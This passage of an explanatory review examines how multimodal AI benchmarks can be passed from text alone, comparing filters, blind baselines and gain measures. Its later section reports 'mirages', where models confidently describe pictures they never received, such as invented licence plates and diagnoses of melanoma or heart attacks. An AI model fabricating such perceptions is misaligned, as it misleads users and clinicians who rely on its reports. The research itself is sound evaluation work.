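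Questions without such clues are harder. LVOmniBench has 89 questions on music perception and 81 on inferring things from sounds. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which could listen, scored 73.0% on the music questions and 67.9% on the sound ones. With the same tools, Opus scored 68.5% and 58.0%, and sound was its worst category.

The developers later added tools that turn sound into text or numbers. One uses a small audio model to describe a stretch of the soundtrack, which raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on 448 music questions from 48.9% to 58.7%. Another measures frequencies. In one question, the model has to work out how many octaves three instruments span as they tune up. With only the pictures and transcript, Opus relied on the instruments' usual ranges and answered three. With the frequency measurements, it found notes near 146.5 and 587 hertz, a ratio of four to one, and correctly answered two.

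### Whether reading a transcript counts as hearing

These results may mean that the benchmarks barely test hearing. In LVOmniBench, 75% of the questions depend on speech, and on those the system can read the words that the other models hear. Gemini's advantage on the music and sound questions is about 12 questions out of 1,014, or 1.2 points on the whole test. A developer could greatly improve a model's hearing and still raise its total score less than by slightly improving its reasoning.

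Some benchmarks are weaker than others. *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?* (2025) showed GPT-4o one frame from each video, without sound, and asked each question twice. GPT-4o was right both times on about 76% of the questions in AVQA, a popular audio-visual test, but on only 4% in WorldSense. Random guessing among four options would be right both times about 6% of the time, so the 4% may be low because GPT-4o refused to answer some questions. Still, one frame is clearly not enough for WorldSense. Daily-Omni and LVOmniBench also depend on the soundtrack, mostly on its words, since scores on each fall 17 points without a transcript.

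The other reading is that transcription is a good way to process speech, because the speech recogniser passes on what most questions ask about. In some conditions, a cascade handles speech better than a speech model does. When Billa added a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 points on a test of judging whether a text is positive or negative, while the cascade lost 2.6. Transcription errors can lead to wrong answers, as when the recogniser in one of Billa's tests transcribed "mountie" as "Amante" and removed the clue that the answer was in Canada. But a speech model can also mishear, and Billa found that Ultravox gave the same wrong answer to that question.

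Both readings are right, and the second largely explains the first. A transcript is nearly as good as the recording for questions about words, so a test made mostly of such questions can't show whether a model hears anything else. The system's 75.0% is good evidence that it can answer questions about videos with speech in them, but no evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 can hear, which nobody involved claims. Gemini's 72.4% calls for the same caution, even though Gemini does receive the sound. Its results on the 170 music and sound questions are better evidence of its hearing than its results on the other 844.

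## Building tests that cannot be passed on text alone

A designer who finds that models can pass a test without the pictures or sound can delete the faulty questions or write better ones. Most repairs start with deletion because it takes less work. But most filters flag a question if models answered it correctly without the pictures or sound, and models answer many questions correctly by luck.

### How many models have to be right

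The usual filter is to give every question to language models without the image and delete the ones they answer correctly. According to Brown and colleagues, MMStar excluded the candidate questions that language models got right, then selected the final set manually. MMMU-Pro began by filtering MMMU in a similar way.

Filters differ mainly in how many models must answer a question correctly before it is removed. For MMGist, Yuan and colleagues removed the 9,465 of 23,250 questions that their audit had flagged because five models averaged above 50% on them (80% for yes/no questions). *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues, 2026) adapted MMStar's rule to questions about traffic accidents, deleting a question if at least two of four language models got it right. The strictest rule is B-Clean, from Asadi and colleagues, which deletes a question if any of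 the models being compared gets it right blind.

All these rules delete some good questions. Suppose the text of a five-option question contains no clue at all, and each model independently picks an arbitrary answer and sticks to it. Each model is wrong 80% of the time, so with three models B-Clean deletes the question with probability

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

The table gives the same calculation for the other rules.

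| Share of clueless questions deleted | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three models right (B-Clean) | 58% | 49% |
| At least two of four right (MMStar's rule, as adapted) | 26% | 18% |
| Average of five above 50% (MMGist) | 10% | 6% |

The higher threshold for yes/no questions in MMGist matters because those questions are the easiest to guess. All five models would have to answer correctly, which would happen once in 32 times if they were guessing at random.

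Lenient rules make the opposite mistake, keeping questions that a model can answer from text alone. Because Yuan and colleagues filtered with cheap models, a question stays in MMGist if only the best models know the answer. *MemLens* (2026), a test of memory for long conversations that include images, is more lenient still. Its text-only judge is told to pass any question whose answer isn't explicitly in the text, even if the judge can make an educated guess. Such a judge would keep "How tall is the refrigerator?" The paper says its filter guarantees that a strong text-only model can't solve the test by guessing, but the prompt lets through questions that can be guessed.

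Designers can also ask one model each question many times. For *CaptionQA* (2025), a language model answered each question ten times with the options in random order, and the designers dropped questions on which it scored slightly above chance, a threshold that depends on the number of options. If the threshold were at least four right out of ten on a four-option question, random guessing would still cause 22% of the questions with no clues in their text to be dropped.

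Apart from the *MemLens* judge, which reads the conversation, these filters give the model only the question and any options, so they miss answers that it could read elsewhere, such as in a transcript. *DR Pixel* (2026), a test of research questions about documents, checks for this. Its text-only solver must search the body text four times and fail on every question about a figure or table. The same solver must then succeed on the questions that the text does answer. The second check matters because a solver too weak to answer anything would pass the first.

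### What B-Clean leaves behind

Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean to three tests, using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in mirage mode. They then compared the models' scores with images on what was left. (An optional extra step, which they skipped here, trains a text-only model on the deleted questions and removes whatever else it can answer.)

| Score with images, before → after | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
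|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The filter removed about three quarters of each test, but not all of those questions were faulty. The overlap between the questions the models got right gives some idea of how many were. If the text gives an answer away, all three models should tend to get that question right. On MicroVQA, they got 456, 468 and 335 questions right without the images. If these successes had been independent, about 219 questions would have survived the filter, and 240 did. The models beat chance, but on largely different questions, as if they ruled out some options on most questions and then guessed.

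The overlap is much greater on the other two tests. If the successes had been unrelated, 354 questions would have remained on MedXpertQA-MM and 251 on MMMU-Pro, but 514 and 428 remained. These tests probably contain many questions that can be answered from the text alone.

### A score below chance

GPT-5.1 got 37 questions right (15.4%) on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is odd because guessing among the five options without using the images would average 48 (20%). A shortfall that large would happen by luck about once in twenty tries, so it isn't conclusive, but the filter gives a good reason to expect a low score.

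B-Clean kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the image, so the model is certain to be wrong whenever it can't read an image and repeats its earlier answer. If it does this on a share $r$ of the images it can't read and guesses at random on the rest, it scores $0.2(1-r)$ on them. It could therefore score 15.4% without understanding any of the images if $r$ is about a quarter, or by understanding 15.4% of them if $r$ is one.

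The deleted questions show that GPT-5.1 does better than this on microscopy in general. B-Clean deleted 346 questions that GPT-5.1 had got wrong without the images, only because one of the Gemini models had guessed them correctly. GPT-5.1's total score with images implies that it then answered at least 148 of these (43%) correctly. It might have answered some of those from text on a luckier run, but it probably answered many by looking and lost credit for them when they were deleted.

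Errors in the answer key also survive this kind of filter. A model that works out the true answer from the text is marked wrong, so the question stays. Yuan and colleagues cite an average error rate of 3.3% in an earlier audit of ten major machine-learning benchmarks. If a test started with that rate, and the filter kept every bad question but only 23% of questions overall, 14% of the filtered test would be bad. That is an upper limit, since some models will match a wrong key by luck. Yuan and colleagues had people check MMGist for such errors in a separate step. Of the 695 questions that none of 12 models got right with the image, 27.8% were defective.

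Asadi and colleagues warn against treating B-Clean scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that were not used in the filtering. A leaderboard would therefore have to redo the filtering for each new model and rescore every model. It would also run out of questions, because ten models guessing independently would remove 89% of the five-option questions whose text gives no clue to the answer.

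### Whether filtering changes the rankings

Asadi and colleagues found that B-Clean changed the order of the three models on two of the three tests, and suggested that the original rankings partly reflected correct answers given without the images. Yuan and colleagues found almost no change in the order of 27 models after all the filtering used to build MMGist. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical orders) was 0.98.

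The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three tests before and after B-Clean, and the only ranking changes were two swaps between second and third place. With only three models, one such swap takes ρ from 1 to 0.5. The 27 MMGist models scored between 40% and 77% on the raw questions, so small changes in rank hardly affect the correlation. Six of them moved by two places or more, including GPT-5, which dropped from fifth to eighth, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which dropped from eighteenth to twenty-second.

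The swaps in ranking after B-Clean are also narrow. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 went from 0.4 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.0 points ahead, a lead of about ten questions. On MMMU-Pro, it went from 8 points ahead to 1.1 behind, or about five questions. Neither new order is secure, but the loss of an 8-point lead is hard to attribute to noise. On the MMMU-Pro questions that B-Clean deleted, GPT-5.1 scored about 79% with the images and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 68%, so GPT-5.1's whole lead came from questions that some model could answer without the images. Perhaps GPT-5.1 was better at working from the text, or perhaps the deleted questions were easier and it makes fewer mistakes on easy questions.

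MMGist's procedure also differs in pooling 18 benchmarks, which reduces the influence of any one benchmark's quirks. Its text filter removes questions that several cheap models can answer from the text alone, rather than every question that one strong model guesses correctly. Its ρ of 0.98 also reflects two other filters. One dropped questions that 12 models nearly always got right with the image, and the other dropped questions with faulty answers, ambiguous wording or unreliable scoring. Together the three filters cut the pool to 7,262 questions and lowered the average score by 20.3 points. Yuan and colleagues don't report the ranking after the text filter alone, so the 0.98 doesn't isolate the effect of removing text shortcuts.

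Preserving the order of the 27 models also doesn't show that the filters chose the right questions. The models differ so much that a random third of the 23,250 questions would probably preserve their order as well.

### Pruning against a random control

Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test gives each question a bias score, which is how well a text-only model does on it after training on the rest of the test. A procedure called Iterative Bias Pruning then deletes a batch of questions with the highest scores, recalculates the scores and repeats. Recalculating is necessary because deleting questions changes the patterns in the test. For example, if a designer deletes most of the counting questions whose answer is 2, the best guess from the text alone may become 3.

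They made the released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with filters written by hand for each type of question. The filters used statistics of the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, and removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

They measured the effect on LLaVA-Video-7B after it had trained on questions from the same templates. Its blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell only from 57.1 to 48.7, so the input gain grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Deleting 54% of the questions at random left the gain at 12.4 on average, so the improvement came from the choice of questions. For Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, the gain rose from 19.2 points to 26.0, compared with 19.4 after random deletion.

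The automated procedure did less well. When it removed questions at the same rate within each question type, LLaVA-Video-7B gained 14.1 to 14.7 points. When it removed about a fifth of the test without separating the types, it did no better than random deletion (12.4 against 12.2).

Pruning helps mainly with models that had learned the patterns. Before the extra training, LLaVA-Video-7B gained about as much from the video on the full test (10.8 points) as on the pruned one (11.0 points). Pruning is also an incomplete fix, since the extra training still raised the blind score by 11.7 points on the pruned test, compared with 18.8 on the original. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their stress test on the remaining questions.

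They also tried the procedure on MMMU, where they had found few patterns to remove. After they deleted 100 questions, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's input gain went from 6.7 points to 7.5. Deleting 100 random questions, repeated a thousand times, gave gains from 4.6 to 8.8, so pruning made no detectable difference. They admit this control is weak, because the model's gain hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

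Pruning also changes what the test covers. VSI-Bench-Debiased lost 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. A filter that drops typical sizes leaves a test with more oddly sized objects than most homes contain. This helps catch guesses, but a score on the test no longer estimates how well a model would judge sizes in an ordinary room. Brown and colleagues released the debiased version as a separate test for this sort of reason.

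### Three filters on traffic accidents

Korkut and colleagues compared filters on multiple-choice questions about accident videos. In one of the tests, MM-AU, every question asks for the cause of the accident, and the wrong options are causes of other kinds of accident. One answer is correct 234 times in the dataset. All four video models they tried did worse with the video than without it.

Besides the adapted MMStar rule and B-Clean, they tested a method of their own, the Shortcut Score. For each question, it takes two numbers:

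$$S = T - V$$

$T$ is high when text-only models answer correctly and confidently. $V$ is the rise in the probability of the right answer when video models receive the video, scaled for the number of options. They deleted questions with $S$ above 0.1, then tested LLaVA-OneVision, which had not been used in any of the filtering, on the remaining questions. The blind scores and gains below are calculated from the accuracies they report.

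| LLaVA-OneVision | Questions | Blind | With video | Input gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MM-AU** (chance 20%) | | | | |
| No filter | 2,453 | 45.7% | 45.5% | −0.2 |
| Two of four models right | 1,252 | 31.5% | 31.8% | 0.3 |
| B-Clean (two models) | 701 | 15.0% | 23.5% | 8.6 |
| Shortcut Score | 836 | 30.4% | 37.8% | 7.4 |
| **VRU-Accident** (chance 25%) | | | | |
| No filter | 6,000 | 50.1% | 63.0% | 12.9 |
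| Two of four models right | 3,926 | 37.2% | 52.8% | 15.6 |
| B-Clean (two models) | 2,709 | 21.8% | 52.4% | 30.6 |
| Shortcut Score | 4,088 | 43.8% | 69.3% | 25.5 |

By Korkut and colleagues' own definition of gain, B-Clean produces the largest gain on both tests, though it also removes the most questions. But they list strongly negative gains for it, and so conclude that it does harm. The figure they list for VRU-Accident, −10.65, is exactly the drop in the score with video after filtering, so someone probably subtracted the wrong number.

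B-Clean also pushed LLaVA-OneVision's blind scores below chance, even though that model's answers weren't used to choose which questions to delete. It must make some of the same guesses as the two models whose answers were used. Filtering on one set of models can thus create the selection effect in others.

The Shortcut Score keeps more questions, but leaves blind scores 10 to 19 points above chance. It also tends to delete questions where the video lowered the models' confidence in the right answer, which helps explain why LLaVA-OneVision's score with video on VRU-Accident rose after filtering. Questions with videos that mislead models are good test items, especially in a test about road safety. Korkut and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on what current models can see.

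### Why filters age

A filter removes only the questions that particular models could answer from text at a particular time. Suppose the filtering model knows 30% of the answers on a four-option test, and a later model knows those and another 20%. Of every 70 questions that survive the filter, the later model knows the answers to 20, or 29%. If it guesses on the rest, it gets about a quarter of them right and scores about 46% from the text alone, even though the filtering model knew none of these answers.

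MMMU-Pro seems to have aged in much this way, since newer models can answer nearly half of its questions without the images, though leaked questions may be part of the reason. Asadi and colleagues note that any public test eventually ends up in training data, and they recommend tests that are private or regularly updated. Yuan and colleagues suggest periodically rerunning their filters with newer models. That works, but each rerun shrinks the test, and scores from before and after it can't be compared.

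### Two pictures for one question

Balanced pairs, like the open and closed umbrellas in the VQA v2 example, avoid much of this problem. NaturalBench, a 2024 test, goes further by matching two images with two questions, so each question has a different answer for each image.

The two photos in a pair come with the same text but have different correct answers, so a blind model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, however much it knows. That model scores zero if the designer gives credit only for getting both right. A model that guesses at random between two answers would get a quarter of the pairs right, or a sixteenth of NaturalBench's groups of four if the questions are yes/no.

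Even a leaked answer key is no use to a blind model here, because nothing in the question says which photo it is about. Knowledge and leaks therefore can't age the test in the way they age a filtered one. (With the photo, a model that had seen the test in training might still recall the answer.)

Balanced pairs also work for sound. Cheng and Lerch edited each music track into two versions in which different instruments enter first. Recordings in which the voice contradicts the words have a similar purpose.

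The main difficulty is finding the second picture. A photographer can make one by opening an umbrella, but a hospital can't easily supply a second scan that fits the same patient's history and shows a different disease. Gu and colleagues found such scans for 40 medical questions. The two pictures may also differ in some irrelevant way, such as the weather behind the umbrella, and a model could use that difference instead, though it would still be using the picture.

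### Making the model write the answer

Open-ended questions have no options to choose from, which prevents most lucky guesses, so strict filtering discards far fewer good questions. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) first removes yes/no questions and questions that offer a choice with "or". It then uses nearly the same rule as B-Clean, dropping a question if any of the paper's target models answers it correctly from a blank white image. A model is unlikely to name the right species of bird by luck, so a correct blind answer is better evidence that the text gave the answer away.

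*Moment-Video* has 764 open-ended questions and 236 multiple-choice ones about brief events in videos. Six models answered them from the text alone.

| | All questions, with video | All questions, text only | Multiple choice, text only | Open-ended, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 31.3% | 14.6% | 26.6% | 10.9% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 27.8% | 6.9% | 23.2% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 8.0% | 25.3% | 2.6% |
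| MiMo-V2.5 | 22.1% | 12.7% | 18.1% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.9% | 3.4% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 16.7% | 6.9% | 22.4% | 2.1% |

The multiple-choice scores are not evidence of a clue in the text. The rule requires the right answer under every order of the options, but a model that guessed arbitrarily and chose the same answer each time would still score about 25% on four-option questions.

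Without the video, four of the models got less than 3% of the open-ended questions right. Seed-2.0-Lite and MiMo-V2.5 got about 11%, perhaps because nearly half of the questions are about how many times something happened, and "twice" is usually a good guess for a short clip. Because scores with the video are low too, MiMo-V2.5 has a retention ratio of 0.57, which is worse than on many multiple-choice tests. The open format lowers the blind score, but it doesn't make the test informative about a model that can barely answer the questions with the video.

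Grading errors can also inflate text-only scores. *Moment-Video* grades answers with a language model that is given the reference answer and the answer being graded but not the video. Three people checked the grader's verdicts on Gemini 3 Flash's answers to all 764 questions and agreed with it about 97% of the time. It accepted between 1.1% and 2.1% of the answers that people rejected. The lowest text-only scores are about the same size, so Gemma-4's 1.3% may come entirely from grading mistakes. A looser grader would distort scores more, as may have happened with the open-ended questions in MMAU-Pro, where audio models did slightly better without the audio.

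The makers also looked for clues inside the video. In one gameplay clip, a character throws three blades and the ammunition counter drops from 30 to 27, so a model that missed the throw could still find the number by subtracting. They masked the counter and checked the clip again, which took more work than deleting the question but kept it in the test.

### A blind score at chance

Some recent tests were published with text-only scores near chance. *SuperMemory-VQA* (Alam, Siam and colleagues, 2026) has 4,853 questions about 52.9 hours of everyday life recorded through AI glasses, such as where someone left an object or whether they skipped a step in a recipe. The options include an accurate answer, a vague one, a wrong one and "unanswerable". Qwen3-8B, given only the questions and options, scored 23.8%, where chance is 25%.

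The questions are about one person's day, and a model can't work out from general knowledge where that person put the scissors. Alam and colleagues conclude that the questions leak very little information.

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, since it comes from one small model tested on the 1,017 questions about one of the ten participants. If a blind model often chose "unanswerable", the sensible reply when it has seen nothing, it would be right only when that was the correct option. Its score would then depend more on how many such questions there are than on clues in the rest. Frontier models without the video might do better, as they did on MMMU-Pro.

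The format may have a weakness that a single blind run wouldn't find. If the vague option is never correct, a model trained on similar questions could learn to ignore it and choose among the other three. AI models also drafted the questions and options before people reviewed them, which may have left other patterns to learn. ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test on which a text-only model learned to beat the radiologists, was written the same way. Alam and colleagues could check for both problems by training a text-only model on nine participants' questions and testing it on the tenth's.

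## What contaminated scores say, and do not say, about perception

Anyone who cites a high score as proof that a model can see or hear relies on an argument that usually goes unstated:

1. The model scored well on the test.
2. A model can score well on the test only if it perceives well.
3. Therefore the model perceives well.

The argument is valid, but blind baselines refute its second premise for many popular tests. For those tests, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the model may still perceive well and other evidence may show that it does.

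A developer can fall back on a weaker premise, that a model that perceives badly is unlikely to score this well. How much that is worth depends on the best score available without perceiving. The team behind *Video-Index* measured this with "attackers", models that get only part of each test item. Some attackers see only the answer options. Others also get the question, the answers to other questions in the test, a single frame or captions, or the frames in the wrong order. The best attacker's margin over chance is the benchmark's exploitability, $\varepsilon$. For a model with score $s$ on a test with chance level $c$, the remainder

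$$s - c - \varepsilon$$

is the part of the score that no tested shortcut can explain. A positive remainder rules out only the shortcuts that someone tested.

The team audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. A benchmark "breaks" when an attacker comes within five points of the score that Gemini 3.5 Flash gets with the full video. Thirty-five broke when attackers had no frames, 27 more broke when they had one frame or captions, and another 15 broke when they had shuffled or shortened video. The other 38 did not break under any attack.

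A benchmark can also break because it is hard. If Gemini scores close to chance with the video, a text-only attacker needs only a similarly low score to match it, and the team found that breaks using the answer options alone were especially common in such cases. Claude Opus 5 was one of the text-only attackers, so on some tests a stronger model without the video may have matched a weaker model that had it. Gemini's scores on the 35 broken benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that it uses the video, but some of those benchmarks may be sound tests that Gemini fails.

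### What each kind of score supports

Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on Video-MME show how much the choice of score matters. It scored 75.0% with video frames and 41.4% in the later text-only run, on a test where random guessing gets 25%.

| Figure | Gemini 1.5 Pro | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 75.0% | The model answers this share of such questions when it has the text and the video |
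| Score corrected for chance | 66.7% | It answers about this share without luck, by whatever route |
| Input gain | 33.6 points | The video raises its score by this much, on balance |
| Gain as a share of the room left | 57.3% | It gets about this share of answers from the video when the text doesn't supply them |

Correcting the raw score for chance removes credit for lucky guesses but not for answers the model gets from background knowledge or the wording of the question. The corrected score is therefore no better evidence of seeing than the raw score.

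The input gain is evidence that the model uses the video, but it is a net figure. It subtracts the questions that a model gets right only without the video, like those Lee found, from the questions it gets right only with the video. It also leaves out questions that the model could answer with or without the video, so the share that Gemini can answer by watching could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

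The last row narrows this range by adding an assumption. Suppose a model can answer a share $v$ of the questions by watching, that this is unrelated to which ones the text gives away, and that it guesses when neither works. The text-only score $b$ leaves $1 - b$ of the questions wrong. Adding the video fixes a share $v$ of those, so the gain is $v(1-b)$ and

$$v = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

This needs no separate correction for chance, because $b$ already includes lucky guesses. But the assumption may be wrong. If the questions a model can answer from text alone are also the easiest to answer by looking, the remaining ones are harder than average, and $v$ understates what the model can see across the whole test.

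None of these figures shows what the model saw. In the *Video-Index* audit, a text reader given captions of 32 frames came within five points of the full-video score on 23 of 78 benchmarks. When the frames were shuffled, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy on the 51 benchmarks that reached the last stage with complete results. A large input gain on such a test is evidence that a model recognises things in frames, but not that it follows events.

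Contaminated scores are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how well any one of them perceives, because removing questions that can be answered from the text alone has sometimes left rankings almost unchanged.

### Progress from one model to the next

Zhang and colleagues conclude that improvements in video benchmark scores come mainly from stronger language abilities, though developers often present them as progress in perception. They split the scores of two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two generations of Gemini on three benchmarks into a text-only part and the gain from the video. The text-only part grew with size and generation, while the gain from the video often stayed flat or fell. They also conclude that the ability to answer from the video sometimes gets worse.

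The first half of the finding is well supported. Averaged over the three benchmarks, text-only accuracy rose from 39.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 46.0% for the 32B version, and from 55.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of this increase may come from leaked answers, which newer models have had more chance to learn. The higher text-only scores still mean that part of the progress on these tests has nothing to do with watching.

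The second half doesn't follow, because a model that answers more questions from text has fewer left on which the video can help. Because of this ceiling effect, if Gemini's ability to answer from the video had stayed the same, its input gain would have shrunk in proportion to the share of questions it couldn't answer from text.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text only | Gemini 3.1 Pro, text only | Expected fall in gain if seeing is unchanged |
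|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 53.3% | 58.2% | 10% |
| Video-MMMU | 52.7% | 61.1% | 18% |
| MMVU | 60.6% | 63.4% | 7% |

A gain of 25 points on Video-MMMU could therefore fall to about 20.6 even if the model's vision were no worse. If the gain stayed at 25, the share of the remaining questions that the model answered from the video would have risen from 53% to 64%. The highest achievable score is also below 100% because some answer keys are wrong or ambiguous, which leaves even less room for a gain.

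The ceiling effect also changes the estimate of how much of an improvement is due to text. In Lee's tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 33.3% with a black screen and 63.0% with the video, while the 72B version scored 37.7% and 70.3%. By subtraction, 4.4 of the 7.3 points of improvement came from text. But better reading raises the score with video only on questions that the model would otherwise have failed. Under the same assumption as before, better reading alone would have added about 2.4 points, and most of the improvement came from the video. Each score is uncertain by a few points because the test had 600 questions, but the example shows that the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether text or video contributed more.

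Image tests provide a counterexample to the general claim. On the three tests for which Asadi and colleagues report counts, the input gain roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, rising from 18.6 to 36.7 points on MicroVQA, from 16.7 to 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM and from 18.4 to 36.4 on MMMU-Pro. Part of the increase comes from lower blind scores, which may only mean that the newer model guesses less readily. But the scores with images also rose by 5 to 13 points, so the gain would have grown even if the blind scores had not changed.

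The ceiling effect doesn't explain every flat result. In Lee's tests, Qwen3-VL-8B had more room to improve than most of the strong models but gained only 10.7 points from the video, while the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 29.7. Either the newer model was worse at interpreting these videos or something went wrong in the run. A faulty run is plausible because a smaller model from the same family did better in another team's tests. Scores with subtitles can't show which explanation is right, since subtitles can hide a real improvement in vision.

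Newer benchmarks also broke more often before any visual input. In the *Video-Index* audit, 34% of those from 2025 and 2026 did so, against 19% of those released up to 2024. The team suspects that language models, which now help write many questions, leave clues in the text. With only 26 older benchmarks, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The evidence is stronger for breaks that depend on the question text or on other questions' answers, because 17 of those 18 were in newer benchmarks.

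### Beating experts

A model that outscores doctors on a test of medical images does not necessarily read the images better, because it may have reached its answers in a different way. Suppose a radiologist scores 30% without the images and 76% with them, while a model scores 60% and 80%. The model wins by four points, but by the formula above, the images let the radiologist answer about two thirds of the questions missed without them, and the model only half.

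In the extreme case, a text-only model beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions. It still could not read a new patient's X-ray, because the clues it had learned were in the multiple-choice questions, which a new scan doesn't come with.

Some text clues, such as the patient's history, also exist in a clinic. A model that uses the history well may diagnose better than a doctor who reads the scan more accurately, so the claim "gives more correct diagnoses than these doctors" could hold even if the model scores high without the images. That is possible only if the test's text resembles the text a clinic would have, which rules out multiple-choice options and clues from question writers' habits. The claim "reads scans better than these doctors" needs a blind baseline for the doctors as well as the model. Evaluators rarely run one for doctors, though it only requires asking some of them the questions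 without the images.

### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

A developer might answer that the model's explanations suggest it used the image, for example when it describes a shadow in the left lung before naming the disease.

Asadi and colleagues tested this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories from brain scans to licence plates. They sent the questions with no image and didn't mention that one was missing. GPT-5 then checked each reply for signs of uncertainty or remarks about the missing image, and replies with neither counted as mirages. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", the rate for most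 models rose to between 90% and 100%.

The replies were detailed. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to name the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Three models received the same question about an object in the sky, and one answered Saturn, another Mars and the third the Moon.

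The 60% figure depends on how the researchers define a mirage. The judge looked for missing caveats, so a confident reply counted as a mirage even if it described very little. Some prompts don't allow a caveat. In one of the two conditions in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), which measures mirages on blank and unrelated images, the prompt asks for the option letter only, so a model that obeys can't mention that the image is blank.

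The invented medical findings lean towards serious disease. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it to describe and diagnose a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray or a pathology slide, 200 times for each type. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and heart attacks that need immediate treatment all came up often. The researchers ran this test on only one model, and invented findings don't always lean this way. GPT-5 answered a Phantom-0 question about a missing chest X-ray with a formal report of healthy lungs.

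*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers an explanation. In ordinary training, a model always gets a matching image, so nothing teaches it what to do without one. If it fills the gap with the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question, it will tend to describe disease, because people mostly collect and ask about scans that show something. Training also does little to discourage ignoring the image. The cost of ignoring it, measured in the training loss, is exactly the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known:

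$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignoring the image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

When the question mostly determines the answer, there is almost no pressure to look at the image. Across the paper's ten kinds of image, having the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points, so the pressure to look probably varies as widely.

Hallucinations and mirages call for different checks. A reviewer can compare a hallucinated detail with the photo, but a mirage has no photo to compare with, and its final answer may be correct. Asadi and colleagues add that the reasoning in a mirage can look the same as reasoning about a real image.

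A fluent description is therefore weak evidence that a model used an image. If a model writes one 95% of the time when it has an image and 60% of the time when it doesn't, a description raises the odds that it had an image by a factor of only about 1.6. If the second figure is also 95%, the description is no evidence.

A model that correctly reads a license plate as BYR 3342 has almost certainly seen it. The detail has to be correct, because models "could make very rare, very specific things up", as Asadi told Live Science in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*. Asadi and colleagues go too far when they write that reasoning traces cannot verify the use of visual evidence, because someone who has the image can check whether a trace correctly reports details that would be hard to guess.

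Zhang and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They recommend examining a model's reasoning to see whether it relied on the video, and they praise their own model for phrases such as "The video is about influence lines in structural engineering", but a model could write that from the question alone. Another of their examples begins "Since the video is likely discussing the pelvis", which sounds like a guess.

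### Two possible sources of a mirage

*Mirage Probes* proposes that models produce mirages in two ways. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may build a false image internally and answer as if it had seen it. Removing clues from the questions would fix only the first kind.

The researchers looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, while the models answered questions with the image present. They labeled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. To keep a probe from learning the topic instead, they reworded each question four times and kept pairs in which one wording produced a mirage-like answer and the other didn't.

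Simple probes of the models' main internal states distinguished the two 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers did worse, but the margin varied. For Ovis, it was 13 percentage points on the radiology test VQA-Rad and one point on MedXpertQA.

The argument for two sources rests on VQA-Rad, where the probes worked best. The wording of the questions raised Ovis's confidence in the right answer on the other two tests, but not on VQA-Rad. Nearly all the mirage-like answers on VQA-Rad were also to questions that seemed to need the image. The researchers infer that the model gets those answers from an imagined picture.

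VQA-Rad differs from the other tests in other ways too, such as having many yes/no questions. A model that reads the scan will often give the same yes/no answer it gave without the scan, so some answers labeled "mirage-like" will come from reading the scan. The hypothesis also failed one check. If the other two tests mix both kinds of mirage, probes should be more accurate when trained separately on questions that need the image and questions that don't, but they weren't. The researchers respond that people and models may need the image for different questions. A much stronger test would be to change the supposed false image inside a model and check whether the answer changes to match.

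Under either account, the description in the answer doesn't come from the picture, so the model's explanation isn't evidence of perception. The dispute still matters for fixing models.

### When an upload fails

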